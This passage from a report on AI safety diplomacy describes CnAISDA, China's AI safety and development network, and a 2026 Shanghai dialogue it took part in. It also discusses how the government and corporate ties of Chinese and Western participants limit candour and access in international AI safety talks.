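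Its largest recent event was a closed evening session on testing and standards for frontier AI, held in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. According to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), more than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks, and presented his team's work on automated testing. I-AIIG describes CnAISDA as "representing China".

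There is no public sign that the CnAISDA network has tested a model in its own name or can require anything of a Chinese company. Its members do such testing separately. CAICT, for example, invited companies to register for its own safety/security assessments in 2026, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes. CnAISDA has given Chinese experts a recognised place in international talks, but so far little visible power in China.

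### What a dialogue needs from its participants

A scientist with no ties to the state could speak more freely, but he might not know what officials think and could not easily bring them a message. Fu Ying knows what officials think and can take messages to them, which is why Americans wanted to talk to her about weapons, but they had to assume that she would not stray far from her government's position. Organisers usually have to give up some candour to get access, and the right balance depends on their purpose. Yao's technical judgement is useful for finding out whether a test for dangerous capabilities works, even if he is guarded about politics, but a former vice minister like Fu is a better guide to whether Beijing would accept the test.

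Western participants also have ties to companies and governments. SCAI (2025) lists OpenAI's head of safety systems among the participants in a 2025 conference on AI safety in Singapore, alongside researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Lab. An OpenAI employee is unlikely to tell foreigners that his company should stop training its next model, and he may have signed agreements about what he can disclose. Former officials and generals took part in the talks with Brookings, and Yoshua Bengio chairs a report that governments commissioned.

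The American government also restricts these exchanges. In March 2026 Chinese scientific societies announced a boycott of a leading AI conference because it had barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing a US sanctions list. A researcher on that list could not publish there even if the Chinese government had no objection.

Chinese experts face tighter constraints than Western ones. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he has criticised companies and governments since. A Chinese scientist who resigned from a state laboratory for the same reason would still face the same censorship, and might still need permission to travel abroad to talk about those dangers.
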